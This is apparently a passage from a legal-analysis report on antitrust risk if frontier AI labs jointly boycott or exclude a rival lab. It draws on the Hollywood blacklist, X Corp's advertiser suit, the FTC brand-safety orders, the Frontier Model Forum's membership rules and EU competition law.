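The film studios shut people out on suspicion. In 1947 the House Un-American Activities Committee held hearings on communism in Hollywood. Ten writers, producers and directors refused to answer its questions, including whether they had ever belonged to the Communist Party. They argued that the First Amendment protected their silence, but they went to prison for contempt of Congress. According to The Nation, the committee openly called for a blacklist, with one member suggesting the "payroll route", and the studios at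 first opposed the idea.

The studios soon gave in. In late 1947 their trade body, the Motion Picture Association of America, issued the Waldorf Statement, which *The First Amendment Right of Political Privacy* attributes to pressure from conservatives in Congress. According to Classic Film Noir's *The Hollywood Ten (1950)* (2025), the studios would dismiss the Hollywood Ten without compensation and would not rehire them unless they recanted. The studio heads also promised not to knowingly employ a communist, and they acknowledged that the policy might hurt innocent people.

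On paper, the Hollywood blacklist looks like a strong antitrust case, because the studios competed with one another for writers, directors and actors and had announced a joint policy on whom they would not hire. The members of the Hollywood Ten each sued their employers for breach of contract, and together they sued the studios under the Sherman Act. DocsTeach's *Albert Maltz et al v. Loews*, a teaching page that draws on the National Archives, records that the contract suits delayed the antitrust case several times. The court set a jury trial for April 7, 1953, but the case was dismissed on March 11. A dismissal so close to trial can follow a settlement as easily as a ruling, so it is weak evidence that the studios acted lawfully.

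Some of the blacklisted filmmakers tried to compete with the studios. Herbert Biberman, one of the Ten, and others formed Independent Productions, according to HistoryNet. They made *Salt of the Earth*, a film about a miners' strike in New Mexico. In September 1956 Independent Productions and its distribution company sued 108 companies and individuals in the film business for $7.5 million and an injunction. The complaint alleged that the defendants had conspired to obstruct the film's production, distribution and exhibition, according to the court's summary in *Independent Productions Corp. v. Loew's, Inc.* (1958). The defendants denied it. The suit failed, according to *Archival Sources*, a guide to collections from the Wisconsin Center for Film and Theater Research.

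This is the Hollywood case closest to E's, because the plaintiffs were companies trying to sell a competing product and alleged that their rivals had cut them off from the people and cinemas they needed. Defendants who deny conspiring can win simply because the plaintiffs cannot prove a conspiracy, so the plaintiffs' loss does not show that such a boycott is legal. A to D could not count on winning that way if they had announced their demand that X give up control.

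A third group sued in December 1960, about a year and a half after *Klor's* strengthened the rule against boycotts. Twelve writers and actors, including three Academy Award winners, sought $7.5 million and an injunction against the major studios, according to The Press' *Hollywood Group Sues To End Film Blacklist* (1960). Their lawyer argued that the Sherman Act forbids agreements not to employ someone. The trial court refused a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the blacklist during the case. The plaintiffs appealed, and in February 1962 the appeals court declined to have all its judges rehear the matter, according to Leagle, a database of court decisions.

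### What goes wrong when suspicion is the ground

HistoryNet reports that the studios extended their unofficial blacklist beyond the Ten after HUAC issued new subpoenas in 1951 to communists, former party members and unaffiliated liberals. By 1960 it reportedly held more than 200 names. No written rule defined which acts put someone on the list, so there was no clear place to stop. A to D might start with X and then have to decide whether to shun an investor who defended X, or a cloud executive who had once worked for E.

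Some people were blacklisted by mistake. Louis Pollock, a film and television writer, could not work under his own name in the 1950s because someone had confused him with another person, according to the Wisconsin Center for Film and Theater Research. A league can check whether a player placed a bet, but nobody had a comparable way to check a suspicion about a writer's loyalty. A to D would have the same difficulty with a rumor about X's private conduct.

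Refusing to answer questions also counted against people. The Ten lost their jobs after they refused, and the plaintiffs in 1960 alleged that the studios had agreed not to hire anyone who invoked the Fifth Amendment or withheld information from a congressional committee. A to D might similarly ask X to take a personality test or answer a list of questions from competitors, then treat a refusal as confirmation of their suspicions. An innocent founder could refuse for many reasons, including not wanting to be examined by rivals.

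The plaintiffs did not believe that the studios feared them. The Screen Writer (1948) printed a complaint alleging that the producers knew their films contained no communist propaganda and took no steps against their employees until the committee's publicity. It claimed the producers then acted so that the whole industry could "appease any wave of hysteria" by offering up a few people. The 1960 plaintiffs similarly alleged that the studios saw them mainly as public relations risks. Dalton Trumbo, one of the Ten, kept writing scripts under assumed names during the 1950s, which fits the theory that his name troubled the industry more than his work did. If A to D had willingly dealt with X for years and stopped the week a senator attacked X, a court would have similar reason to doubt that safety was their motive. A politician's encouragement would not excuse them, because it would not exempt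 them from the Sherman Act.

Suing can also expose the target to the same questions that led to the boycott. In *Young v. Motion Picture Ass'n of America, Inc* (1961), a decision in the suit filed in December 1960, the plaintiffs asked the judge to stop the studios' lawyers from questioning them under oath about their political beliefs and associations. If A to D argued that their fear of X was reasonable, they would likewise ask for X's messages and for testimony from former colleagues, and X might tell E to settle rather than hand over the messages. E might also need a preliminary injunction within weeks, and the blacklisted writers and actors were refused one when they asked.

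## How have recent claims of boycotts against controversial owners fared?

None of the main recent cases has produced a court ruling that a boycott over an owner, a policy or a cause was illegal. A federal judge in Texas dismissed a suit by Elon Musk's company X against advertisers that left Twitter after he bought it. By July 2026 no court had tried Musk's claim that OpenAI asked investors not to fund its rivals. Governments have had more success, mostly through settlements. The largest advertising agencies accepted limits on how they decide where ads appear, and the asset manager Vanguard paid $29.5 million to settle a suit over climate commitments. X's defeat would do little to protect Labs A to D, because the judge's reasoning depended on the advertisers not acting for X's competitors.

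### The advertisers that left Twitter

Advertisers try to keep their ads away from material that would embarrass them, which the trade calls brand safety, and many worked on this through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an initiative of the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA). Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. In August 2024 X sued WFA and a few advertisers, including Mars and CVS, and it later added others such as Nestlé, Shell and Lego. X alleged that at least 18 GARM members stopped advertising on Twitter in the last two months of 2022 and dozens more cut their spending substantially, according to MediaPost's *Musk Taps Former U.S. Solicitor General To Represent X*. X called this a boycott and said it cost the company billions of dollars.

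The defendants denied any agreement. According to MediaPost's *WFA, Advertisers Press Judge To Throw Out Musk 'Boycott' Suit*, they said that GARM's standards were voluntary and that no "GARM Rules" required anyone to leave. They argued that an email from the Danish energy company Ørsted showed it had decided for itself that advertising on Twitter was unwise. One of X's own exhibits also seemed to help them, because in it GARM's leader told an advertiser that GARM made no recommendations and that each member decided at its own discretion.

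Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's suit on March 26, 2026, without deciding whether the advertisers had agreed on anything. She held that X's lost revenue and lower prices did not establish antitrust injury, the requirement that the bowling centers failed to meet in *Brunswick*. She wrote that the only harm X claimed was that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X", as quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm for Tyson Foods.

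Boyle considered two ways the boycott might have harmed competition, according to long extracts in Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content Isn't An*, whose own commentary is hostile to X. One was that a competitor of X might have been behind it. She contrasted X's case with an earlier one in which, as she described it, a large hospital wanted a health-care network to shut out a competitor so that the hospital could charge more, and the network agreed in order to get the hospital's business. X had not alleged that Pinterest or any other social media company had played a similar role.

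GARM also did not stand between X and its customers, unlike the lumber retailers in a 1914 Supreme Court case who had blacklisted wholesalers for selling directly to the public. GARM did not buy ad space from X and resell it, so Boyle treated its members as customers who had decided not to buy. She dismissed most of the claims with prejudice, which means X cannot file them again. She dismissed several foreign defendants for lack of jurisdiction, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2026 First-Quarter Update* (2026). A similar suit by the video platform Rumble had already failed before her because it had no real connection to Texas.

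Like the large hospital, Labs A to D compete with the firm being shut out, here E, and could expect to win its customers. A cloud provider that dropped E to keep the labs' business would be doing what the network did. E could therefore allege what Boyle found missing from X's complaint.

The ruling would be more useful to E's customers. Suppose 20 hospital groups agreed not to buy E's models because they distrusted X, the founder in the example. Under Boyle's reasoning, E would probably lose a suit against them unless one of the four labs had organized the agreement. The outcome would be less clear if E sold a coding tool and A to D agreed to stop buying it for their own staff. They would be customers, like the advertisers, but also competitors who could gain from E's decline.

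### What the appeal could change

X appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, and the Justice Department sided with X in August 2026. The department argued that Boyle had analyzed antitrust injury incorrectly, according to *DOJ Backs X Corp.'s 5th Circ. Advertiser Boycott Appeal* (Koenig, 2026).

The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, explained the supposed mistake in a brief filed for neither party. It argued that a court considering antitrust injury should assume the boycott was illegal and ask whether the plaintiff's loss results from the way the boycott reduced competition. Whether the boycott reduced competition at all is part of the merits, and the institute took no position on it. On this view, X had alleged the right kind of injury because it claimed that buyers with enough combined power to hold down a seller's earnings had jointly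 refused to buy from it, and that it lost revenue as a direct result.

In *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* (2026), John Yun, a law professor at George Mason University, disputes that a boycott's victim must show that one of its own competitors was involved. He argues that when members of a trade association bargain together for better terms, the harm falls directly on whoever they are bargaining with. He cites *Professional Engineers*, *Indiana Federation of Dentists* and a 1990 case about lawyers who stopped taking court-appointed clients until their fees rose. These decisions make it hard to argue that a boycott is illegal only if the victim's competitors take part. But federal agencies brought all three cases, and agencies do not have to show antitrust injury, so the decisions are weaker support for a private plaintiff like X.

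By early November the advertisers had filed their answer, arguing that X sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Musk bought it (Perlman, 2026, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*). If X wins the appeal, it will still have to show that the advertisers agreed with one another and that competition suffered. Emails like the one about members' discretion would then matter a great deal. A victory for X would put the 20 hospital groups at more risk but change little for A to D, who would probably fail Boyle's test as well as the Justice Department's.

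WFA left the case before its final result. Four months after winning in the trial court, it settled with X and promised not to restart GARM or form anything similar, according to WFA (2026). It had already closed GARM in August 2024, days after X sued. GARM had only two full-time staff, as Fortune (2024) reported, and by then it was also paying outside lawyers to answer a congressional investigation. X's chief executive at the time, Linda Yaccarino, welcomed the closure and said that no small group should be able to "monopolize what gets monetized". Techdirt argued that X had achieved its aim without needing to win. An industry body with a small budget could therefore close over a boycott claim long before a judge ruled on its merits.

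### The FTC's orders against advertising agencies

Within three weeks of Boyle's ruling, the FTC treated GARM's standards as part of an illegal scheme. On April 15, 2026, the FTC and eight Republican state attorneys general announced settlements with WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, which buy advertising for brands. The FTC alleged that these firms and their main competitors, Omnicom and Interpublic, had worked through trade associations to set a common "Brand Safety Floor" aimed at "misinformation". The complaint alleged that many conservative publishers lost ad revenue as a result, according to State AG Report's *FTC, Republican AGs Settle "Brand Safety" Collusion Case*.

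The FTC's theory concerns competition among advertising agencies for clients, while X's complaint focused on X's own losses. One agency could offer a cautious bank strict standards, and another could offer a video game company looser ones at a lower price. The FTC argues that a shared minimum standard let the agencies avoid that competition.

No judge has ruled on the FTC's theory. The three agencies neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, according to Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and 'unlawful collusion' between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*. Havas, the last of the six large agencies, accepted a similar proposed order after the FTC had made its orders against the others final.

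The FTC had developed the model for these orders a year earlier, when Omnicom sought to buy Interpublic for $13.5 billion. To get the merger approved, Omnicom agreed not to deny publishers advertising because of their political or ideological viewpoint, except at the "express and individualized direction" of a client (FTC, 2025). The final order seems broader than the draft because it also covers viewpoints about whether news reporting is true, according to MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions*. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, complained that the FTC had ignored the more likely harms of merging the third- and fourth-largest American agencies. Omnicom's consent is weak evidence of what the law requires, because a company waiting for merger approval will accept terms that it might have defeated in court.

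Under the exception for individual clients, an advertiser acting alone can still tell its agency to avoid a website for any reason. An agency can't make that choice for all its clients on political grounds, or agree with another agency to do so.

A to D could face the same theory if they adopted a minimum standard that E was bound to fail, such as a rule that no responsible lab lets a founder hold voting control. Labs compete partly on safety, and some customers might prefer a lab with a strong founder who can resist pressure from investors. A to D would say that they were worried about danger, not politics, and the orders against the agencies bind only the companies that signed them. But the agencies could also have said that they were protecting clients from false reports, and the FTC still called the result political. If X had campaigned for one of the parties, E could easily describe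 the boycott the same way.

### Climate pledges and coal

A lawsuit over coal has survived in court, though only at an early stage. In November 2024, Texas and other Republican-led states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, which manage funds that own shares in most large American companies. The states allege that the three joined climate groups and used their shares in competing coal companies to press those companies to mine less, which raised energy prices. The asset managers deny this, and BlackRock has said it makes no sense to suggest that it invested in companies to harm them.

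The conduct alleged in *Texas v. BlackRock* is closer to a joint cut in production than to a refusal to deal. The case is relevant here because the defendants acted in support of a cause and the states had no direct evidence of an agreement. Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the states' case continue in August 2025. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025), he relied on the defendants' membership of the same climate initiatives, similar public commitments, meetings with coal companies' managers and similar votes on disclosure. ESG Today reported that he called the inference of a conspiracy "a close call" and acknowledged that the states might be unable to prove their claims.

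The states also had an easier time pleading harm than X did. Boyle wrote that typical antitrust injuries include higher prices and lower output, and the states alleged both. E would want to plead the same kinds of harm, with evidence that A to D raised prices or released models more slowly once E was in trouble.

The evidence of agreement in the example could easily be stronger than in the coal case. Suppose A to D belonged to the same safety body, signed a statement about founders who hold too much power, and then each asked the same cloud provider about its contract with E. A judge who took Kernodle's approach would probably let E demand the labs' emails. Joining the body and signing the statement would both be lawful, but they could still be used as evidence of an agreement.

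Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. Besides paying the $29.5 million, it agreed not to use divestment, or the threat of it, to influence companies' behavior, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026). Its U.S. businesses must also stay out of groups with climate-focused investment goals, ESG Dive reported. BlackRock and State Street chose to fight, and in March they asked the judge to remove claims based on what electricity buyers had paid, arguing that those buyers were too far removed from coal. The states opposed the request in April.

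### OpenAI and its investors

Musk also brought the recent claim closest to one of A to D's five acts, pressing investors. In late 2024 he and his AI company, xAI, added antitrust counts to his existing suit against OpenAI. They alleged that OpenAI, while raising money, had told investors not to fund several rivals, including xAI, and called this a group boycott. Sam Altman denied in the litigation that OpenAI had barred investors from backing rivals. He said investors with continuing access to its confidential information would lose that access if they made more than a passive investment in a competitor.

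In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied a preliminary injunction against the alleged requests without deciding whether they were legal. Still, xAI had raised about $6 billion in December 2024, which makes it hard to argue that investors had abandoned it.

The court then postponed the antitrust counts while it tried Musk's main claim, that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. He wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). In May 2026 the jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. The verdict did not address investors, but the trial may make it harder to prove that OpenAI suppressed competition, because witnesses spent much of the three weeks describing how fiercely AI companies compete, according to Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*.

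In July Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider the antitrust claims, though Swift and Wilts (2026) thought the claims' prospects were unclear because the judge had been skeptical. They also noted that Musk appeared to be the only private litigant to challenge the AI industry's alliances so broadly. A to D would therefore find hardly any decisions about AI companies to rely on, whether favorable or unfavorable.

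If the claims go forward, the outcome will depend largely on whom OpenAI made agreements with. A promise from one investor to OpenAI would be vertical, so under *NYNEX* xAI would have to prove harm to competition. To show a horizontal agreement, xAI would need evidence that investors relied on one another's promises when making their own, as the toy makers did in *Toys "R" Us*.

Acting alone, Lab A could probably adopt the policy Altman described, because an investor who sits in on A's planning meetings and also advises E could carry secrets between them. The policy would be much harder to defend if A to D adopted it together, since four competitors would then be setting terms for access to capital. It would be harder still to defend if it covered investors who never see confidential material, or if it named only E, because the need to protect secrets would not explain either choice.

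### Would federal enforcers take E's side?

In each dispute they recently entered, federal enforcers sided with the target or against the group acting on principle. The Justice Department supported X's appeal, the FTC brought the cases against the advertising agencies, and both filed a joint statement supporting the states' legal theory in the coal suit. All of these disputes involved grievances that Republican officials had taken up, so the pattern may reflect the present administration's priorities more than how enforcers treat boycotts in general. If X were out of favor in Washington, A to D might expect officials to leave them alone.

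Counting on that would be risky. E would have four years to sue, which is long enough for a new administration to take over, and a state where E employed thousands of people would have reason to act sooner.

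## Can the Frontier Model Forum or a standards body refuse or expel a lab?

An industry body can probably refuse or expel a lab lawfully if the reason relates to the body's work and the lab can still compete without being a member. Courts have been hardest on bodies whose members could shut out their own competitors, or whose members stopped supplying firms that failed a test. Labs A to D could probably defend excluding E from a pool of security secrets because it failed an independent audit, but they would have great difficulty defending an exclusion based on a vote on whether they trust X.

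### Who can join the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Members fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. If that board controls admissions, an applicant's competitors decide whether to admit it.

The 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three requirements. An applicant must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a record on safety, which includes publishing its guidelines for managing risks, supporting outside evaluations and having a review process that can delay a release. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

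A lab can be months behind the leaders and still meet the first requirement, because the Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for a year or more.

E would easily pass that test, and none of the requirements mentions who controls the applicant. A to D could not use the requirements to reject E over X's votes unless they stretched the meaning of "a proven commitment to AI safety". The page lists no deadline for a decision, no right to reasons or an appeal, and no grounds for expulsion, though the Forum's by-laws may cover these.

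The Forum's requirement that members publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society could cause trouble. A founder who thinks those risks are exaggerated might refuse, even if the lab's security is excellent, and then complain that the Forum rejected the lab over an opinion. The FTC's orders against the advertising agencies suggest that current enforcers might be sympathetic to that complaint.

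### What non-members lose

The main benefit of membership is an information-sharing agreement that all members signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says that the agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), threats, such as attempts to break into a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. By February 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security weaknesses and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026). They had also used the agreement to develop test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

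A non-member has to discover these things itself or wait for someone to publish them. Meanwhile, a jailbreak that the members have already blocked might still work on its models. But a lab can train and sell models without any of this. SpaceXAI develops its Grok models outside the Forum, which suggests that membership is not essential, at least for a company with a lot of money.

The agreement's full text is not public, as a commenter noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell how the members enforce it or what happens to one that misuses the data. The Forum says it intends to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Sharing could reduce its antitrust risk more than changing its admission rules would, because a lab that receives the warnings loses much less by not being a member.

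It is unclear whether SpaceXAI ever applied to join the Forum. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI* described Meta and Musk's "newly-launched xAI" as left out when the Forum began, and called Meta's absence a snub. The article gives no evidence that anyone turned either company away, and Meta has since joined.

Non-members have probably lost little on distillation so far, because the members had not discussed a joint defense when Meserole, the Forum's director, testified. He also said that distillation had helped cut the U.S. lead over foreign models from 12 to 18 months to between 4 and 6, as Just Security reported. The members' caution is understandable, because a list of accounts suspected of distillation is also a list of customers that competitors might jointly turn away, while a jailbreak report mainly helps a lab make its model safer. In its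 May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Forum called for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing.

### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a second body, which could have more power over outsiders than the Forum does. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 proposed a U.S. body that would test the most powerful models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He modeled it on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. The government would oversee the AI body too, industry would fund it, and its staff would include independent experts and open-source representatives,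 according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

The government has not taken on that role. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, and a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. By late September the three labs planned to go ahead without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report in The Information that they hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The reports did not cover what it could do to a lab that refused to comply.

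The labs had not settled the membership rules either. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* reported that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, were not expected to face evaluation in the first round, though they might later if their models became capable enough. It also reported fears that the body would make it harder for competitors to enter the industry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. OpenAI's Sam Altman defended coordination as a way to ensure the industry has enough time to develop AI safely.

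It is too early to accuse the body of exclusion while it has no rules and has refused nobody. Still, three competitors would be choosing the threshold at which other companies have to submit to tests. They would have less legal protection than FINRA, because no statute directs them to regulate their industry and no agency supervises them. The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats antitrust as the central legal limit on such bodies, which can enforce their rules by controlling membership, certification and access to markets.

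### When members can block their competitors

In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court considered a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that shared news. Its by-laws forbade members to sell news to nonmembers. A newspaper that competed with no existing member could join fairly easily. If a competing member in the same city objected, the applicant had to win a majority vote of the members and pay a large sum, which would have been more than $1 million for a New York paper.

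The Court held the AP's by-laws illegal despite the AP's argument that newspapers could buy news from other agencies. It reasoned that a newspaper could still suffer badly if it couldn't buy from the largest agency or any of its members.

The order the Court upheld let the AP keep choosing its members, but barred an applicant's competitors in its own city from setting the terms of its admission. It also required the by-laws to declare that the AP would not consider how admission would affect competition with those competitors.

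Frontier labs would find the AP order hard to copy. A newspaper in Boston did not compete with one in Dallas, so the AP had plenty of members who could judge an applicant fairly. Almost every frontier lab competes with every other, so if labs A to D wanted a disinterested decision about lab E, they would have to give it to someone outside the industry.

The AP was also the largest source of wire news, which every newspaper needed. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, a court today would ask whether the labs' body had comparable power.

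### When failing a test cuts off supply

The American Gas Association, whose members included the utility Peoples Gas and makers of gas burners, tested gas appliances and gave approved ones its seal. In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), a company whose burner had twice failed to win approval alleged that the tests were not objective and that its competitors, who belonged to the association, influenced them. It also alleged that Peoples Gas and another utility refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. Lower courts dismissed the case because the company had not shown harm to the public in general. The Supreme Court reversed, relying on *Klor's*, and held that the company did not have to show wider harm because it had alleged an agreement that left its customers with a burner they could not use.

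Cloud providers could do to a lab what the gas utilities did to Radiant Burners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all belong to the Forum and sell computing power. If a standards body denied E a certificate and cloud providers agreed to host only certified labs, E could still design models, just as Radiant Burners could still make burners, but nobody could run them. A court would probably see this as an agreement to cut off E's supply, whatever the certificate measured.

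The body would face less antitrust risk if it published the test results and let each provider decide how to respond. A provider might still drop E because it feared an attack on its own data centers. But if A to D told providers what decision they expected, E could argue that the same agreement still existed outside the body's rules.

Competitors can also control an honest standards body's decision by recruiting new members to vote their way, as in the Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. A maker of plastic tubing for electrical wires asked the association to approve its product. An expert panel agreed, but the proposal also needed approval at the association's annual meeting. Steel producers, whose own tubing would face new competition,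 recruited 230 people to join the association, paid their expenses, and told them to vote no. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

The steel producers had broken none of the association's rules, but a jury still found that they had restrained trade illegally. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the largest of them, Allied Tube. It rejected the argument that the producers were only trying to influence governments that might adopt the code, and held that the association did not count as a legislature just because governments often adopted its code.

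Even if an honest committee wrote a sensible security standard, A to D could lose in the same way by sending enough employees to the final meeting to add a requirement that only their own data centers could meet. An email asking staff to attend because the change would "finish E" would matter more in court than the text of the standard.

### When nobody gives a reason

Harold Silver traded securities in Dallas. He was not a member of the New York Stock Exchange, but private telephone wires to several member firms let him get prices and trade quickly. In 1959 the Exchange ordered those firms to disconnect him, and officials refused to tell him why when he asked. His business suffered, and he sued.

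In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court accepted that the Exchange's duty under federal securities law to regulate its members could excuse some conduct that would otherwise violate antitrust law. But the duty did not excuse cutting off Silver's wire connections to member firms without notice, an explanation or a chance to answer. The Court thought fair procedures would discourage anticompetitive decisions and give later courts something to review.

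In *Silver*, a hearing was a condition of the partial antitrust exemption that Congress had implied for stock exchanges, so the case does not create a general right to a hearing. The lack of one did not decide *Northwest*. No statute directs AI labs to regulate one another, so A to D have no comparable exemption to lose. A fair hearing also would not legalize a rule that let them cut off E's computing power.

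Procedure still matters as evidence. If A to D gave E one written reason in May and a different one in court the next January, a judge would doubt both. They would be much more believable if they had written down their reason at the time, tested themselves against the same rule, and shown that E had failed to correct a specific fault.

### What a defensible rule would contain

A body that wants to be able to refuse labs should publish its criteria before it has a particular lab in mind. The criteria should describe conduct that matters to the body's work, such as how a lab stores confidential reports, who can read them and how quickly it reports a breach. A criterion such as "responsible leadership" would be too vague, because a lab could not tell whether it complied and the members could change the meaning to suit themselves.

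The criteria should bind existing members too. If A to D joined before the rule and never had to meet it, they could keep out E for a weakness they shared. The simplest solution would be to give members the same check as applicants, on the same schedule and with the same penalty for failing.

An applicant that fails should receive notice of the fault, the evidence for it and time to correct it. It should also be able to appeal to people who did not make the first decision. Some evidence might be secret, for example if D reported that E had leaked D's data. The body could show that evidence to E's outside lawyers or an independent expert, but not to X. E could not respond to a summary as vague as "concerns from members".

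Employees of competing labs should not make the final decision. It could instead go to a panel of academic security researchers, auditors and retired judges whom the body pays for a fixed term and cannot dismiss over a ruling. A to D could still put pressure on the panel by cutting its budget if it kept admitting their competitors. Funding the panel several years in advance would reduce that risk.

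Two recently signed California laws may soon make outside assessors easier to find. They would create a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Neither law authorizes a private body to exclude anyone, but a body that relied on a registered auditor could more easily show that its members had not chosen one biased in their favor.

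A lab that is already leaking secrets could do a lot of damage while it waits for an expulsion hearing, so the body also needs a rule that lets it suspend the lab's access to the data immediately and hold the hearing within, say, ten days. It should suspend only the access that creates the danger. If E had leaked jailbreak reports, it could still attend a public workshop on testing models. The body should decide separately whether to end E's membership.

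Finally, a lab outside the body should be able to get the information it needs for safety. The AP, by contrast, barred its members from selling news to non-members. An AI body could send urgent warnings to non-members, or let each member share its own information with anyone. If A discovered that criminals were trying to steal E's model, E would need to know which accounts to block, but not how A had detected them. The Forum's plan to share with non-members could become a way to pass on such information. This would also protect E's customers, who have done nothing to justify losing the warnings.

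### The audit rule

A rule requiring members to pass an independent security audit could meet these conditions. Members share descriptions of weaknesses in their models, so a leak at one lab endangers the others. An auditor can check the locks, logs and access rights that prevent leaks, and E can improve them without changing its owner.

The rule might address some of the worry about X. Suppose an auditor found that E met 57 of 60 requirements, and that one of the three failures was that X could read every confidential report without anyone's approval. E could fix this by requiring two other people to approve X's access, and X could keep 55% of the votes. A to D would have a legitimate reason to keep E out of the data pool until it made that change.

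An audit requirement would not be unusual. In December 2026 the White House said that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia had promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news service. The companies also promised minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The agreement is voluntary, and David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Even so, A to D would look less suspicious if they asked E for something that much of the industry had already agreed to.

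The details could still make the rule illegal. An audit that cost $2 million a year would take 0.01% of the revenue of a lab earning $20 billion, but 20% of the revenue of a startup earning $10 million. The body could charge fees in proportion to revenue, or require less of a lab that only receives warnings. The auditor should not sell consulting services to A while deciding whether E passes, and the members should not be able to vote down a result they dislike.

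If E refused to take the audit, the body could turn it away with little risk, provided that A to D had all taken the audit. They shouldn't treat the refusal as proof that X was hiding something. If E objected to the auditor, the body could let it choose another from an approved list.

### The distrust rule

The rule "No member may be controlled by a person whom the others distrust" fails almost all of these conditions. It depends on how E's competitors feel, not on what E has done. X could become unacceptable after E cut its prices, without having broken any rule. An appeal panel could check the vote count but could not decide whether the members' distrust was justified.

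The rule would also be unequal. It would apply to every member on paper, but a lab controlled by its founder could break it, while a lab with thousands of small shareholders and no controlling owner never could. E could comply only if X gave up control, whereas the AP's by-laws at least let a rejected newspaper join by winning a vote and paying.

Even this rule would not always be illegal, because much would still depend on what E lost by being excluded. If the body controlled a valuable pool of threat data, A to D would have to explain why an audit could not have protected it. If cloud providers had agreed to supply only members, the case would look like *Radiant Burners*, and a court might find the rule illegal without considering A to D's justification.

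A to D could instead adopt a rule about the conduct they fear, under which an independent panel may bar anyone who has misused shared data, including a lab's owner, from seeing it again. They would probably object that X could order E's staff to hand the data over. To prevent that, the body could keep the most sensitive data on its own computers. E would submit a hashed prompt and learn only whether it matched a known attack. E would then never hold the full list for X to take, and it could stay in the pool.

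## Would European and British law give a different answer?

A boycott of E would probably be illegal in the European Union and Britain too. European and American law are more likely to differ on milder acts, such as a rule about who may see shared security data, because European judges sometimes accept public-interest justifications that American judges would refuse to consider. American labs could not ignore EU law, since it covers agreements that foreign companies make abroad if they substantially affect competition in the EU.

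### How Article 101 works

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between businesses that may affect trade between member states and that have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. It also covers decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a definite agreement. It would therefore apply to a membership rule that A to D adopted through an industry body.

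An agreement restricts competition "by object" if it is so harmful by nature that nobody has to prove its effects. Price-fixing cartels are the usual example. In the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice wrote that some agreements that shut a competitor out of the market also qualify. Judges look at the agreement's terms, its economic and legal setting, and the aims it objectively serves. Neither a legitimate aim nor the lack of any wish to harm competition is decisive. Anyone challenging an agreement outside this category must show an appreciable effect on competition, by comparing the market with how it would have worked without the agreement.

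This resembles the American choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason, except that EU law never rules out a justification in advance. Under Article 101(3), even a restriction by object is lawful if the agreement:

1. improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
2. gives users a fair share of the benefit;
3. imposes no restriction that isn't indispensable to achieving it;
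4. does not let the firms eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

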